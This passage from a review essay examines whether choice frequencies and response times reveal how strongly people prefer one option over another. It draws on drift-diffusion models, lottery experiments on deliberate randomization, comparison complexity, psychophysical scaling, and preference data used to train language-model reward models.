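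Both formulas depend on n and d in the same way, so once there is enough data for the formulas to hold, whichever method is better for a hundred answers is also better for a million. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest a small trial of both methods on items whose values are already known. When they fitted the models to data from their own experiments, comparisons gave more accurate estimates in tasks where the noise in comparisons was low enough.

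### The drift-diffusion model

A customer who picks coffee every morning may still take longer to choose it over some alternatives than over others. People tend to decide faster when the options differ more. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites evidence of this from tasks as simple as picking the larger of two numbers, and from a 1937 experiment on favourite colours. The drift-diffusion model expresses this relationship as a formula.

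In the model, a person gathers evidence about two options until it clearly favours one of them. The running total of evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a rate d, which is proportional to the difference in utility, while also fluctuating at random. The person picks coffee if the total reaches an upper barrier at a, and tea if it reaches a lower barrier at −a. A large utility difference makes choices fast and mistakes rare. A larger a makes choices slower but more consistent.

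Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a simple version of the model with these formulas:

p(coffee, tea) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ad))

mean decision time = (a/d) × tanh(ad), or a² if d is zero

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with log-odds of 2ad, where a is the height of the barrier and d is the drift. If the drift equals the difference in utility, then β is 2a, so a careful chooser is someone who requires more evidence before choosing.

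To combine choices with times, count each coffee as +1 and each tea as −1. At the moment of decision, the running total is a for a coffee and −a for a tea, so its average is a times the mean choice. But the total is also the sum of the drift and the random fluctuations. The drift contributes d for every second of deciding, and the fluctuations average out to zero. The average total is therefore also d times the mean decision time. Setting the two expressions equal gives:

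mean choice / mean decision time = d/a

For one person with a fixed barrier, this ratio is proportional to the utility difference. It is still informative when choices are almost unanimous, because the decision time keeps falling after the mean choice has nearly reached 1. The table shows this for a barrier of 1.

| Choice frequency | Mean choice | Mean decision time | Ratio (d/a) |
|---|---|---|---|
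| 60% | 0.20 | 0.99 s | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.87 s | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.43 s | 2.30 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.29 s | 3.45 |

Between 99% and 99.9%, the mean choice rises by less than 2%, but the mean decision time falls by about a third.

If the model is right, using response times can greatly reduce the number of choices needed. With a barrier of 1, the standard error of the ratio is one divided by the square root of the total seconds the person has spent deciding. Matching the precision that 100 choices at 80% give without response times takes 64 seconds of decision time, or 74 choices at 80%, 150 at 99% and about 220 at 99.9%. At 99.9%, choices alone would require 16,000.

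Decision times can also help separate careful people with small stakes from careless people with large ones. Multiplying the log-odds, 2ad, by the ratio d/a gives 2d², which doesn't depend on the barrier. The careless café customer had a quarter of the careful customer's β and four times the utility gap. In this model, she has a quarter of the barrier and four times the drift, so she decides sixteen times as fast.

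This works only if a given difference in utility produces the same drift in both customers and their evidence is equally noisy. Otherwise, a customer who thinks slowly would look like one who cares little, because the method has replaced the unknown β with an unknown speed of thought.

### Learning from choices and times together

Li and colleagues tested the ratio in a program that has a fixed amount of a person's time to find their favourite option. They used three datasets of human choices and response times. In one, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with a reference snack ten times. In another, 42 people made 60 to 200 choices between pairs of foods, knowing they would get one food at random from the chosen pair. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person, then simulated that person's answers to the program's questions 300 times.

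In all three datasets, the program identified the favourite more reliably with choices and decision times than with choices alone. A version that used only choices but concentrated on closely matched pairs did worse than either. Closely matched pairs take longer to answer, and the program can't identify them in advance. The answers came from the drift-diffusion model, so these tests measure how much decision times would help if people behaved exactly as the model describes.

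Measured response times also include the time a person needs to take in the options and press a button, which psychologists call non-decision time. Li and colleagues found that failing to subtract it hardly affected the program's success, but the program only had to find the best option. Estimates of the size of a gap are more sensitive to this error. The snack participants' non-decision time averaged 0.37 seconds. If an observer didn't subtract this from the times in the table above, the gap at 99.9% would appear to be 3.1 times the gap at 80%, instead of 5.0 times.

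The ratio requires an average decision time for each pair, which many datasets lack because nobody answered the same question twice. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) therefore uses a program to predict the average time from the features of the options. Simply dividing by a prediction that was 10% too high would make the estimated utility difference about 9% too low.

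They first make a rough estimate of the utility difference, r, and then correct each choice for how long it took. If Y is the choice (+1 or −1), T the actual time and t the predicted time, the program fits its final estimate to Y − (T − t)r instead of Y. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in t and r. If t is 10% too high and r is 10% too low, the final estimate is only about 1% too low.

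Sawarni and colleagues also prove that, when utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, the error of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the weights. The error grows far more slowly when the estimate also uses response times. They confirmed this advantage on artificial data and on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 computer-generated images that people had compared. For Pick-a-Pic, they used an existing image-scoring program as the true utility and simulated both the response times and the choices, which replaced the ones people had made. Like the tests by Li and colleagues, these experiments don't show whether real response times behave like the simulated ones.

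### Recovering preferences without a noise distribution

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer make much weaker assumptions than those of the drift-diffusion model. They allow the customer's preference to vary in any way from morning to morning, and require only that she decides faster when she feels a larger difference between the options that morning.

If we assume so little about the noise, choosing coffee 80% of the time doesn't even show that she values coffee more on average. Suppose that on 80 mornings coffee seems better by 1 unit, and on the other 20 tea seems better by 9. On average, tea then seems better by 1 unit. We could detect this from her response times, because she would choose tea very quickly.

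Let F(coffee)(t) be the share of her coffee choices that she makes within t seconds, and F(tea)(t) the same for tea. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove that coffee must have at least as much utility as tea if, for every t:

F(tea)(t) ≤ [p/(1−p)] × F(coffee)(t)

Multiplying both sides by 1−p makes the condition easier to picture. For any time limit, the customer must make at least as many coffee choices as tea choices that each take no longer than the limit. Each limit corresponds to a minimum size of the difference she feels, so differences of at least that size must favour coffee at least as often as tea. If that holds for every size, the average difference can't favour tea. Suppose the customer with the lopsided preferences takes one second to choose tea and three to choose coffee. With a limit of two seconds per choice, she has 20 tea choices and no coffee choices, so she fails the condition.

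An observer who assumes a logistic or normal curve loses nothing by using this test, because the preferred option provably always passes it when the noise is symmetric. The same has been proved for standard drift-diffusion models.

The theorem recovers only the order of two options, but response times can also rank preference strengths if the noise is symmetric. Suppose a customer chooses coffee over tea 80% of the time. Tea seems better on 20% of mornings, so by symmetry, coffee's advantage is more than twice its average on another 20%. Those mornings produce her fastest coffee choices, which make up 0.2/0.8, or 25%, of all her coffee choices. The time that separates the fastest quarter from the rest is therefore how long she takes when coffee's advantage is exactly twice its average. In general, this time is the (1−p)/p percentile of the response times for the preferred option, where p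 is the fraction of the time she chooses it.

Suppose that time is 2 seconds when she chooses coffee over tea. She also chooses coffee over cocoa 90% of the time, and the corresponding percentile, the 11th, is 1.5 seconds. The difference in value between coffee and cocoa must then be larger than the difference between coffee and tea, so she prefers tea to cocoa, even though the observer has never offered her that choice. Neither the mean nor the median response time would justify this conclusion. The inference allows the noise to differ between the two pairs, but it requires that she take equally long to act on a given difference in value in both.

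If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, another theorem gives a formula for how often she will choose tea over cocoa, without assuming a logistic or normal curve. The published version, *Time Will Tell* (2021), calls the accuracy of its predictions "remarkable".

### What else makes people slow

A response time can be long for many reasons besides a weak preference. For example, people differ in how much evidence they want before they decide. Li and colleagues estimated this amount, called the barrier, at 0.7 to 2.5 across the 42 people in the food experiment. If two people at those extremes were both indifferent between two foods, one would take about half a second on average to choose and the other about six seconds. An observer who compared their times directly would wrongly conclude that the faster person had a much stronger preference.

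Reading time is a larger problem when the options are long texts. Sawarni and colleagues point out that non-decision time is often treated as constant for images but may depend on the text in language tasks. Someone comparing two long answers might read for two minutes and decide in three seconds, so a slightly longer text could hide any effect of preference strength on response time. Attention also varies, especially among online workers, who may answer a message halfway through a question.

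One response is to measure attention. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning for Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding*, tracked the eyes of 30 people choosing between mobile phone contracts. Their model separates a person's baseline speed from how much that person speeds up as the gap in value grows. It also treats the time people spend looking at each feature of a contract as a sign of how much that feature matters to them. They report that adding this information brought the model closer to people's actual preferences, but collecting it requires an eye tracker.

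*ResponseRank*, from December 2025, describes a simpler method that compares response times only within groups where they should be comparable, such as one person's answers. It ranks the answers in each group from fastest to slowest and trains a program to assign larger utility differences to the faster ones. Because the method uses only the order of the times within each group, it doesn't require a formula for converting seconds into utility, and a person who is slow at everything doesn't distort the results.

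In tests with simulated choices and response times, the method needed only 61% to 83% as much data as the Bradley–Terry model to predict choices or recover utility differences equally well. It did worse when the researchers shuffled the times, so much of the improvement came from the times themselves.

Ranking by real response times within each person did not help on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared answers written by language models, with four people judging each pair. Ranking by how much the four judges agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of learned rewards, by 3 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry model. Ranking by whether people called their preference slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

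The researchers suspect that the way MultiPref collected its data is partly to blame. Besides choosing an answer, people had to rate the strength of their preference, judge the answers on several criteria and justify their decisions, and the recorded times included all of this work. A dataset that timed only the choice would be a fairer test.

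## Whether people's inconsistency follows strength of preference

How often people choose an option can reveal how strongly they prefer it only if they err less often as the gap in value between the options widens. Experimenters test this by giving people the same choice several times, mixed in with others. The results are hard to interpret because people may change their answers for several reasons, some of which would distort the inference even if errors did become rarer as the gap grew.

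### Reasons for choosing differently

In the usual economic model, the café customer works out the value of each drink correctly, and random noise then shifts the result. Woodford (2019), in *Modeling Imprecision in Perception, Valuation and Choice*, points out that economists often interpret this noise as a real change of taste. If so, a customer who orders tea on 20 mornings out of 100 wants tea on those mornings, and a program that always ordered her coffee would be wrong a fifth of the time. If the tea orders are mistakes, the program would be right every day. The formula and the estimated gap in value between the drinks are the same in both cases.

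Woodford sees no reason to assume that noise enters only at the end of a decision. A person may also misjudge an option's features, such as its price or size, before combining them into a value. He describes an experiment in which people judged at a glance which of two sheets had more Xs typed on it. To be right three times in four, they needed a difference of about 3 Xs when the first sheet had 25, 12 when it had 100 and 32 when it had 400.

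Khaw, Li and Woodford (2020), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, propose that people perceive sums of money in a similar way. They start from a model in which the mind represents a number n by a value drawn from a normal distribution centred on log n, with the same standard deviation ν for every n. The probability of judging n₂ to be larger than n₁ is then:

Φ( log(n₂/n₁) / (√2 ν) )

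Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The probability depends on the ratio of the two numbers, so equal differences can produce very different frequencies. Suppose a customer chooses between jars of sweets at a glance, values every sweet equally, and 80% of the time picks a jar of 25 over a jar of 20. Under this model, she will pick 105 over 100 only 57% of the time. She gains five sweets in both cases, but an observer using the Bradley–Terry model would conclude that her preference was 4.7 times as strong in the first, because the first two jars are easier to tell apart.

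Noisy perception can also bias choices. In the theory of Khaw and colleagues, even a person who cares only about average winnings will accept a bet half the time only if the odds are better than fair. A 50% choice frequency therefore doesn't mean the two options are equally good for her. Khaw and colleagues report that people whose choices are more random also tend to avoid small risks more, as the theory predicts. They also cite an experiment in which people chose between lotteries more consistently when the payoffs covered a narrower range, so β may depend on the other options a person has been choosing between.

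### Mixing on purpose

The customer may also vary her orders deliberately. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) describes a model by Cerreia-Vioglio and co-authors in which a person is unsure how to value money and has several utility functions. For each function, she finds the certain sum that is as good as a given lottery, and she values the lottery at the smallest of these sums. When choosing between two lotteries, she considers every way of randomizing between them and picks the best.

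Suppose she has two utility functions. In the first, each pound above £10 adds a quarter as much utility as a pound below it. In the second, the same drop happens at £30. Lottery A gives an 80% chance of £30 and otherwise nothing. Lottery B gives an 80% chance of £10 and a 20% chance of £110.

| Option | Worth by the first function | Worth by the second function | Her valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
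| A | £18 | £24 | £18 |
| B | £30 | £18 | £18 |
| Half A, half B | £24 | £21 | £21 |
| Two-thirds A, one-third B | £22 | £22 | £22 |

She values A and B equally, but she does best by choosing A two-thirds of the time, because each lottery makes up for the other's weakness. An observer using the Bradley–Terry model would infer a preference of 0.693 for A, although she has no preference. Her choice frequencies still depend on value. If A's chance of paying £30 rose to 90%, she would value A at £24 and choose it 80% of the time. An experiment could therefore find that people choose more consistently as the gap in value between options widens, even if all their inconsistency were deliberate.

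### The first betting experiment

In 1951, Mosteller and Nogee published an experiment testing whether people's bets fit expected utility theory. Woodford reproduces the results for one participant, who repeatedly decided whether to pay 5 cents for an even chance of winning a larger prize. At several intermediate prizes he sometimes accepted and sometimes refused, and he accepted more often as the prize rose.

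This was early but limited evidence that people err less when more is at stake. The researchers chose which participants' curves to show. They also took the prize that a person would accept half the time as the point of indifference, which assumes that a utility gap of zero corresponds to a choice frequency of 50%. Because only the prize varied, any of noisy values, noisy perception of the prize or deliberate mixing could have produced a rising curve.

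### Separating the estimate from the test

Testing whether errors become rarer as utility gaps grow requires knowing the gaps, and estimating them from the same choices makes the test circular. The estimation procedure assumes that errors are rarer at larger gaps, and it adjusts the utilities until the choices fit that assumption as closely as possible. Even people who chose by tossing a coin would pick some kinds of bet more often than others by chance. The procedure would assign higher utilities to those bets, so people would appear to have mostly chosen what they preferred.

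Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point to earlier work by two of their team that estimates utilities from one part of the data and tests them on the rest. The two researchers first showed why this split is needed by simulating 93 people who each made 170 bets at random. When they estimated and tested utilities on all the choices, a smooth S-shaped curve appeared, as if larger utility gaps had led to fewer errors, but the curve vanished once they split the data.

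They then analysed the choices of 93 real people, who each decided 170 times whether to pay 10 cents to bet on a card game. They estimated each person's utilities from the odd-numbered decisions and tested them on the even-numbered ones, then did the reverse. The results still followed the curve. People went against their estimated utilities 27% of the time overall, but nearly half the time when the gap between the options' utilities was close to zero and almost never when it was largest. Gaps in average winnings, which ignore each person's attitude to risk, predicted errors less well.

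The card game also tested one form of noisy perception, in which people find it harder to compare an 8 with a 7 than with a 2, even when the difference doesn't affect their chance of winning. But the numerical distance between the cards had no robust effect on errors. People could still have misperceived the prizes or the odds, which did affect what a bet was worth.

### The same question three times in a row

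Agranov and Ortoleva tested whether people deliberately mix their choices. They gave 80 students ten questions, each a choice between two lotteries that paid according to the roll of a four-sided die. In three questions, one lottery dominated the other, meaning that it gave at least as high a chance of reaching every sum and so was at least as good on any reasonable view of money. Three were "easy", meaning that one lottery was clearly better without dominating, and four were "hard".

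Students first answered each question three times, with other questions in between and no warning that any would repeat. The fourth time, they could also pay 5 cents to let a simulated coin decide. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, this time knowing in advance that the questions would repeat. The researchers paid out on only one randomly chosen decision from these two parts, so students had no reason to vary their answers to spread risk.

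When the repeats were far apart, 90% of students gave different answers to at least one question, and 71% did so when the repeats came in a row. Almost all the inconsistency was in the hard questions. Most students who changed their answers between consecutive repeats said they did so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify. Of all students, 29% paid for the coin at least once. When new participants answered one hard question three times in a row for ten times the money, half of them gave different answers.

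Agranov and Ortoleva argue that noise can't explain this. A student's mood or taste should barely change between a question and its immediate repeat, and the student has little reason to weigh up the same two lotteries again. So, they argue, the 61% of students who were inconsistent both when repeats were far apart and when they were in a row (leaving aside the dominated lotteries) must have been mixing on purpose. But they acknowledge that this assumes the noise stays the same between consecutive questions. If each answer involves a fresh draw of noise, ordinary mistakes could produce the same pattern.

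They also claimed that, after accounting for whether a question was hard or easy, the difference in expected utility between the lotteries added little to their predictions of who would be inconsistent. If they are right, this directly weakens the case for inferring how strongly a person prefers an option from how often they choose it.

### The reply

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed these data and concluded that the "hard" questions were simply those with small gaps and the "easy" questions those with large gaps. The average winnings of the two lotteries differed by at least 15 tokens in every easy question and by at most 7.25 in every hard one (a token was worth 5 cents). Agranov and Ortoleva had used a pilot experiment to sort the questions, labelling them hard if people split evenly and took a long time to answer, but small gaps should produce both of these results. Because no question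 had a gap between 7.25 and 15 tokens, the label captured most of the gap's effect, so a regression that included both couldn't show that the gap was unimportant.

They then ran three new experiments. The abstract calls all three preregistered, but the paper gives registration numbers only for the second and third.

In the first, 103 students in Zurich answered 20 questions once each, and the researchers used these answers to estimate the students' utilities. The students also answered 37 other questions four times each, with the repeats spread out. Seven of these came from the earlier study, and 30 were new questions of intermediate difficulty. Students answered inconsistently in 50% of cases for hard questions, 16% for the new ones and 1.5% for easy ones. Across the 37 questions, the correlation between the average utility gap and the average consistency of the answers was 0.71.

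The same students then chose how to mix each pair of lotteries. They picked one of five urns, each holding four balls, with zero to four balls for lottery A and the rest for lottery B. A student who picked the urn with three A balls and one B ball wanted a 75% chance of lottery A. If that student had been trying to create this mixture in the first part, they should have chosen A three times out of four.

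Students picked a mixed urn 945 times, and its proportions matched their earlier choices in only 15% of those cases. Deliberate randomizing would not always produce an exact match, since someone who chose A with a probability of 75% each time would often end up with two or four As. But if students had randomized in the urn's proportions, their choices would have matched about 41% of the time. They would also have given the same answer all four times in about 25% of cases, but they did so in 61%. In about half of the cases where a student had answered inconsistently, the student later picked an urn with only one kind of ball. Deliberate mixing therefore seems a poor explanation for most of the inconsistency in spaced choices.

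The second experiment changed the utility gaps directly. Online, 225 people saw the same 37 pairs twice, once at full value and once with a "tax" that halved every prize, which should shrink the gaps. Each time, they could let a free coin toss decide. People chose the coin slightly more often with the tax, in 5.5% of choices against 4.7% without it.

One result doesn't fit well with the explanation that people toss coins because they are close to indifferent. Even after the tax, the two options' average winnings differed by more in the easy pairs than in any untaxed hard pair, so people should have tossed coins less often for the taxed easy pairs than for the untaxed hard ones. They tossed coins more often, in 8.7% of choices compared with 4.7%.

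In the third experiment, another 221 people answered the seven questions from the earlier study eight times each, four times without a coin and four times with one that cost nothing, 10p, 30p or 50p. They took the free coin 11.9% of the time and a costly coin 4.5% of the time, and 165 of them never took a costly one. Yet without a coin, their choices were inconsistent in 32% of cases, and more often when the estimated utility gap between the options was small. Coin tosses had no statistically significant relationship with the gap.

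In a questionnaire, most people who noticed the repeats said they had tried to answer consistently. Of the 31 who hadn't tried to, ten described hedging or something similar and twelve said they had changed their minds. So a minority of people deliberately vary their choices, and how often they choose each option may reflect a mixture they like.

The reply leaves the results for consecutive repeats largely unexplained. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept them as convincing evidence that people like to randomize when an experimenter makes the possibility obvious. They suggest that noise could also vary between consecutive answers, but they did not test this. The evidence on spaced choices is more relevant to the café customer, who orders once a day and has no reason to think of her orders as a series.

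### When one option dominates

The rule that small gaps produce many errors can fail when one lottery dominates the other. In one of Agranov and Ortoleva's questions, the first lottery paid 17 or 18 tokens with equal probability and the second always paid 17. The first paid only half a token more on average, but just 6% of students answered inconsistently. On a hard question with a gap of 7.25 tokens, 39% did. Someone who inferred strength of preference from these frequencies would conclude that half a token mattered more to students than 7.25. As with the red and blue buses, a small advantage is easy to see when two options are otherwise alike.

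Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found the same thing in their own data and acknowledge that it is a problem for models that add independent noise to each option's value. They favour models in which a person's attitude to risk varies instead. In these models, a person may choose the riskier of two lotteries when she is feeling less cautious than usual, but she never chooses a dominated lottery because it is worse at every level of caution.

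### Conflicts between attributes

In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) examine deliberate randomization again with new lotteries. In their experiment, 109 students in Rome chose between the lotteries in each of ten pairs, first four times with other pairs in between and then three times in a row. Students departed from their first answer in 34% of easy choices and 38% of hard ones when the repetitions were spaced out, and in 20% and 27% when they were consecutive. The researchers attribute the drop to lapses of attention or memory in the spaced phase, and most of the remaining inconsistency to strategy.

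They argue that people randomize when the most noticeable features of two lotteries conflict, such as when one has the higher average payoff and the other has a better chance of the top prize. After adjusting for other factors, the odds that a student departed from their first answer were about 2.4 times as high in these pairs as in other pairs. On this account, students occasionally try for the top prize because neither lottery is better in every respect.

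The abstract contrasts this explanation with one based on differences in average payoff. But in the regression that includes attribute conflict, each extra unit of difference in average payoff also lowers the odds of a switch by about 20%. An earlier regression in the same paper, with a different set of variables, shows no such effect. The data include only seven pairs in which neither lottery dominates, too few to separate the effects of several features reliably.

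Average payoff is also a rough substitute for utility. Manghi and colleagues didn't estimate each student's utilities, and the gaps that predicted errors well in the card game were gaps in utility. A conflict between attributes may simply make two lotteries closer in overall value for a particular student. The formula that Manghi and colleagues propose at the end of their paper makes randomization more likely when the difference in overall value is small, so it too links inconsistency to strength of preference. They disagree with Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mainly about whether people are inconsistent on purpose.

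Their evidence for the top-prize motive also has a problem. They find that when students chose the lottery with the better chance of the top prize, they were more likely to have departed from their first answer. But if most students first chose the other lottery, most departures would be toward this one, whatever caused them.

### The shape of the curve

The experiments that estimated utilities separately give good evidence that people err less as the utility gap between the options grows, at least for choices between lotteries in which neither option dominates. This relationship is much clearer for averages than for individuals. In the Zurich experiment, the estimated utility gap explained only about 5% of the variation in how consistently each student answered each question. Some of the remaining variation is chance, because four answers are a crude measure of consistency, but an observer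 should still be wary of inferring much from a few choices by one person.

These results don't establish a particular link function. Telling the logistic curve from the normal curve takes thousands of choices per pair, and the Zurich students made four per pair. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report much the same conclusions whether they put the noise in the utilities or in the attitude to risk, so the pattern holds under both models of error and can't be used to tell which is right.

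Splitting the data prevents a researcher from finding a relationship in random choices, but the researcher still has to assume some curve to estimate the utilities from the first part of the data. If that curve is wrong, the estimated gaps between utilities will be too large in some places and too small in others, even if they are in the right order. A plot of errors against those gaps can then show that errors become rarer as the gaps grow, but not how fast.

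## When a choice frequency misstates how much something matters

Even if people err less often as the gap in value grows, other things may also affect how often they err. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two pairs of answers from a language model. The answers in one pair are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling error. In the other pair, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. People would pick the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

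How often a person picks the better option depends on how easily they can recognize it, as well as on how much they care. Almost anyone can spot a misspelled word, while a wrong dose may look plausible to a reader with no medical training. If that reader picks the safe answer 70% of the time and the correctly spelled one 99% of the time, the log-odds are 0.85 and 4.6, and spelling appears to matter more than five times as much as safety. Frequencies near 100% are also hard to compare. If a model chooses both a medical correction and a spelling correction nearly every time, its preference for the medical correction could still be twice as strong, because a frequency of 99% gives log-odds of 4.6 and 99.99% gives 9.2. Measuring a frequency as high as 99.99% takes tens of thousands of choices.

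How often a person chooses an option may reflect how easily they see the difference between the options rather than how much that difference matters to them. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) assumes that differences in a single "psychometric utility" represent both how intensely a person prefers one option and how easily they can compare the two. No such utility exists for a person who finds some important differences hard to see.

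### Easy and hard comparisons

Two options are easy to compare if they are nearly alike, or if one is better in every respect. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, retell an example that others attribute to the statistician L. J. Savage. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child would immediately choose it over the plain bicycle, but still can't decide between it and the pony. The plain bicycle and the pony were equally attractive, so if only the difference in utility mattered, the child would choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony just as readily.

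In a 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. For the same difference in area, the inmates were right 85% of the time when the rectangles had similar shapes and 67% when they had different shapes. An observer using the Bradley–Terry model would conclude that the difference in area was about two and a half times as large when the shapes were similar.

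Choice frequencies can also misstate how strongly people prefer one lottery to another. In an experiment described by He and Natenzon, researchers adjusted two lotteries for each of 21 students until the student chose them about equally often. A third lottery dominated one of the two, and students chose it over that one 95% of the time but over the other only 78% of the time. The gap in utility should have been about the same in both comparisons.

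Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that comparisons are hard when people have to weigh an advantage on one feature against a disadvantage on another. One of their examples uses these phone plans:

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte | Total for 20 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $11.00 | $3.45 | $80.00 |
| Y | $10.95 | $4.45 | $99.95 |
| Z | $32.00 | $1.60 | $64.00 |

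A customer who uses 20 gigabytes a month saves $19.95 by choosing X over Y and $35.95 by choosing Z over Y. X is obviously better than Y because it costs only five cents more a month and a dollar less per gigabyte, while comparing Z with Y takes some arithmetic. A customer in a hurry could easily choose X over Y more often than Z over Y, even though choosing Z saves more.

In Shubatt and Yang's experiments on lotteries, delayed payments and goods with several features, people were 15 percentage points more likely to change their answer when a question was repeated if its trade-offs were the hardest rather than the easiest. The researchers report that neither closeness to indifference nor differences between people fully explains this.

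Differences between people can explain some of the other evidence. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) discusses an experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. These figures could mean that KitKat and fruit snacks are hard to compare, but they would also arise if everybody chose without error and 39% of people liked fruit snacks best. Si finds that differences between people are enough to explain the failures of strong stochastic transitivity in this experiment and in one on judging images. Differences in taste explain the rectangle results less well, because questions about area have correct answers, though people might still be biased towards different shapes.

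### Dividing the gap by a distance

He and Natenzon study a model, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976, that divides the difference in utility by a distance between the options:

p(a,b) = F( (u(a) − u(b)) / d(a,b) )

Here F is an increasing link function and d is the distance between the options, which is larger when they are less alike. If d is the same for every pair, this is the ordinary model, in which only the utility difference matters. If F is logistic, 1/d acts as β, so each pair in effect has its own β.

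Suppose a traveller can choose a trip to Paris, the same trip with a small cash bonus, or a trip to Rome. The trips have utilities of 1, 1.2 and 0, respectively, and F is the logistic curve.

| Comparison | Utility gap | Distance | Gap divided by distance | Choice frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris with bonus over Paris | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 | 98.2% |
| Paris over Rome | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73.1% |
| Paris with bonus over Rome | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 76.9% |

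She chooses the bonus far more often than she chooses Paris over Rome, although getting Paris instead of Rome is worth five times as much to her as the bonus. The Bradley–Terry model would estimate the bonus at 4 and the difference between the cities at 1, so the estimated ratio would be off by a factor of 20.

This mistake could lead to a bad decision. Suppose a program must book her either three plain trips to Paris, or two trips to Paris with the bonus and one to Rome. Compared with the first plan, the second gains 0.4 from the bonuses and loses 1 by replacing Paris with Rome, so the program should book the first. The Bradley–Terry estimates put the gain at 8 and the loss at 1, so a program using them would book the second. He and Natenzon call the gap divided by the distance the strength of preference, but this decision depends on the gap itself.

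The third comparison would alert an observer to the problem. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that she will choose Paris with the bonus over Rome 99.3% of the time, and every model based on utility differences alone predicts at least 98.2%. She actually does so 76.9% of the time. He and Natenzon prove that their model can fit a set of frequencies if and only if the frequencies are moderately transitive. This means that if a is chosen over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, then a is chosen over c more often than the smaller of those two frequencies, unless all three frequencies are equal. The traveller's choices meet this condition because 76.9% is more than 73.1%.

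A similar reversal may occur in frogs. Female túngara frogs choose mates by their calls. In an experiment by Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan, they chose call A over call C 84% of the time and B over C 69% of the time. Natenzon (2016), in *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, fitted a model of this kind to the frogs' choices. He estimated a smaller gap in value between A and C (1.02) than between B and C (2.53), because A and C were much more alike. These estimates depend on his model, but they are consistent with the frogs choosing B over A 63% of the time.

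### Confusions and direct judgments

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether the ease of telling two things apart measures the distance between them. Thurstone built his scales from how often people confuse two things, and Fechner's law can be read the same way. Stevens (1957), in *On the psychophysical law*, instead used scales based on people's direct judgments of how strong a sensation is, and these scales differ systematically from the ones based on confusion.

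Stevens separates qualities of "how much", such as loudness, brightness, heaviness and length, from qualities of "what kind" or "where", such as pitch and position. A barely detectable difference in pitch seems about equally large anywhere on the scale, while a barely detectable difference in loudness seems larger between loud sounds than between quiet ones.

Suppose people confuse lines of 10 and 11 centimetres as often as lines of 100 and 110, as Weber's law implies. A scale built from how often people confuse lines would then put both pairs equally far apart. But according to RIT's *Stevens' Power Law*, perceived length is proportional to physical length, so the second difference should look ten times as large as the first.

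Luce's model has the same ambiguity, because the same choice frequencies fit either a difference in u or a ratio in w. In this example, w is the length and u is its logarithm. If value is a magnitude like length, utilities inferred from errors may understate the gaps between very valuable options.

Direct judgments also have errors. In one of Stevens's experiments, people adjusted tones to divide a 40-decibel range into equal steps of loudness. They set the middle tone 5 to 8 decibels higher when they listened in ascending order than in descending order. Rating scales with a fixed set of categories are also distorted, because people use narrower categories where they can tell things apart easily. So a rating from 1 to 5 may partly measure how easily people can tell the options apart, which direct ratings were supposed to avoid.

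### The theorem on ordinal data

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no program can reliably choose the best language model from ordinal comparisons alone. Suppose two models behave differently on only two prompts, with one giving the better answer to a medical question and the other to a request for a poem. Two developers could agree about which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their recorded comparisons would be identical, so the program would recommend the same model to both, and one of them would get the wrong model.

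A ranking alone doesn't show how to split one budget between two trips, and the same problem arises when training a model on people's choices. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 examples during such training and found that the model ended up performing worse on 27 of them than at the start. Training had traded off performance on those examples against the others without any information about how much each mattered.

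But the proof assumes that the recorded comparisons contain no errors. If they contained Boltzmann errors with the same β on both prompts, choice frequencies would reveal which prompt mattered more to each developer. The theorem therefore doesn't refute the inference from choice frequencies. To refute it, Whitfill and Slocum rely on the spelling example and on the fact that most datasets contain only one comparison of any two answers.

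They also prove that the developer needs values measured in the same unit for all prompts, although adding a constant to the value of every answer to one prompt changes nothing. The Bradley–Terry model provides that unit by assuming that β is the same for every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum propose using money as the unit instead.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 willingness-to-pay judgments from five people, who compared two answers to a prompt and stated the most they would pay to get the better one. For some judgments, they stated the value relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. Stating an amount took only about 6% to 10% longer than choosing an answer.

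They then trained one model on the payments and another on the choices, and tested how well each predicted payments for new pairs. The model trained on payments had a 55.92% lower mean squared error. This is good evidence that the payments aren't just noise, since noise can't be predicted, but weak evidence that they measure importance better than choice frequencies do. A model trained on payments will probably predict them better than one trained only on choices. It also had more information per pair, because an amount is more informative than a single choice even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. And squared error penalises a model whose estimates are all twice as large as they should be, even though the relative sizes of the gaps are right.

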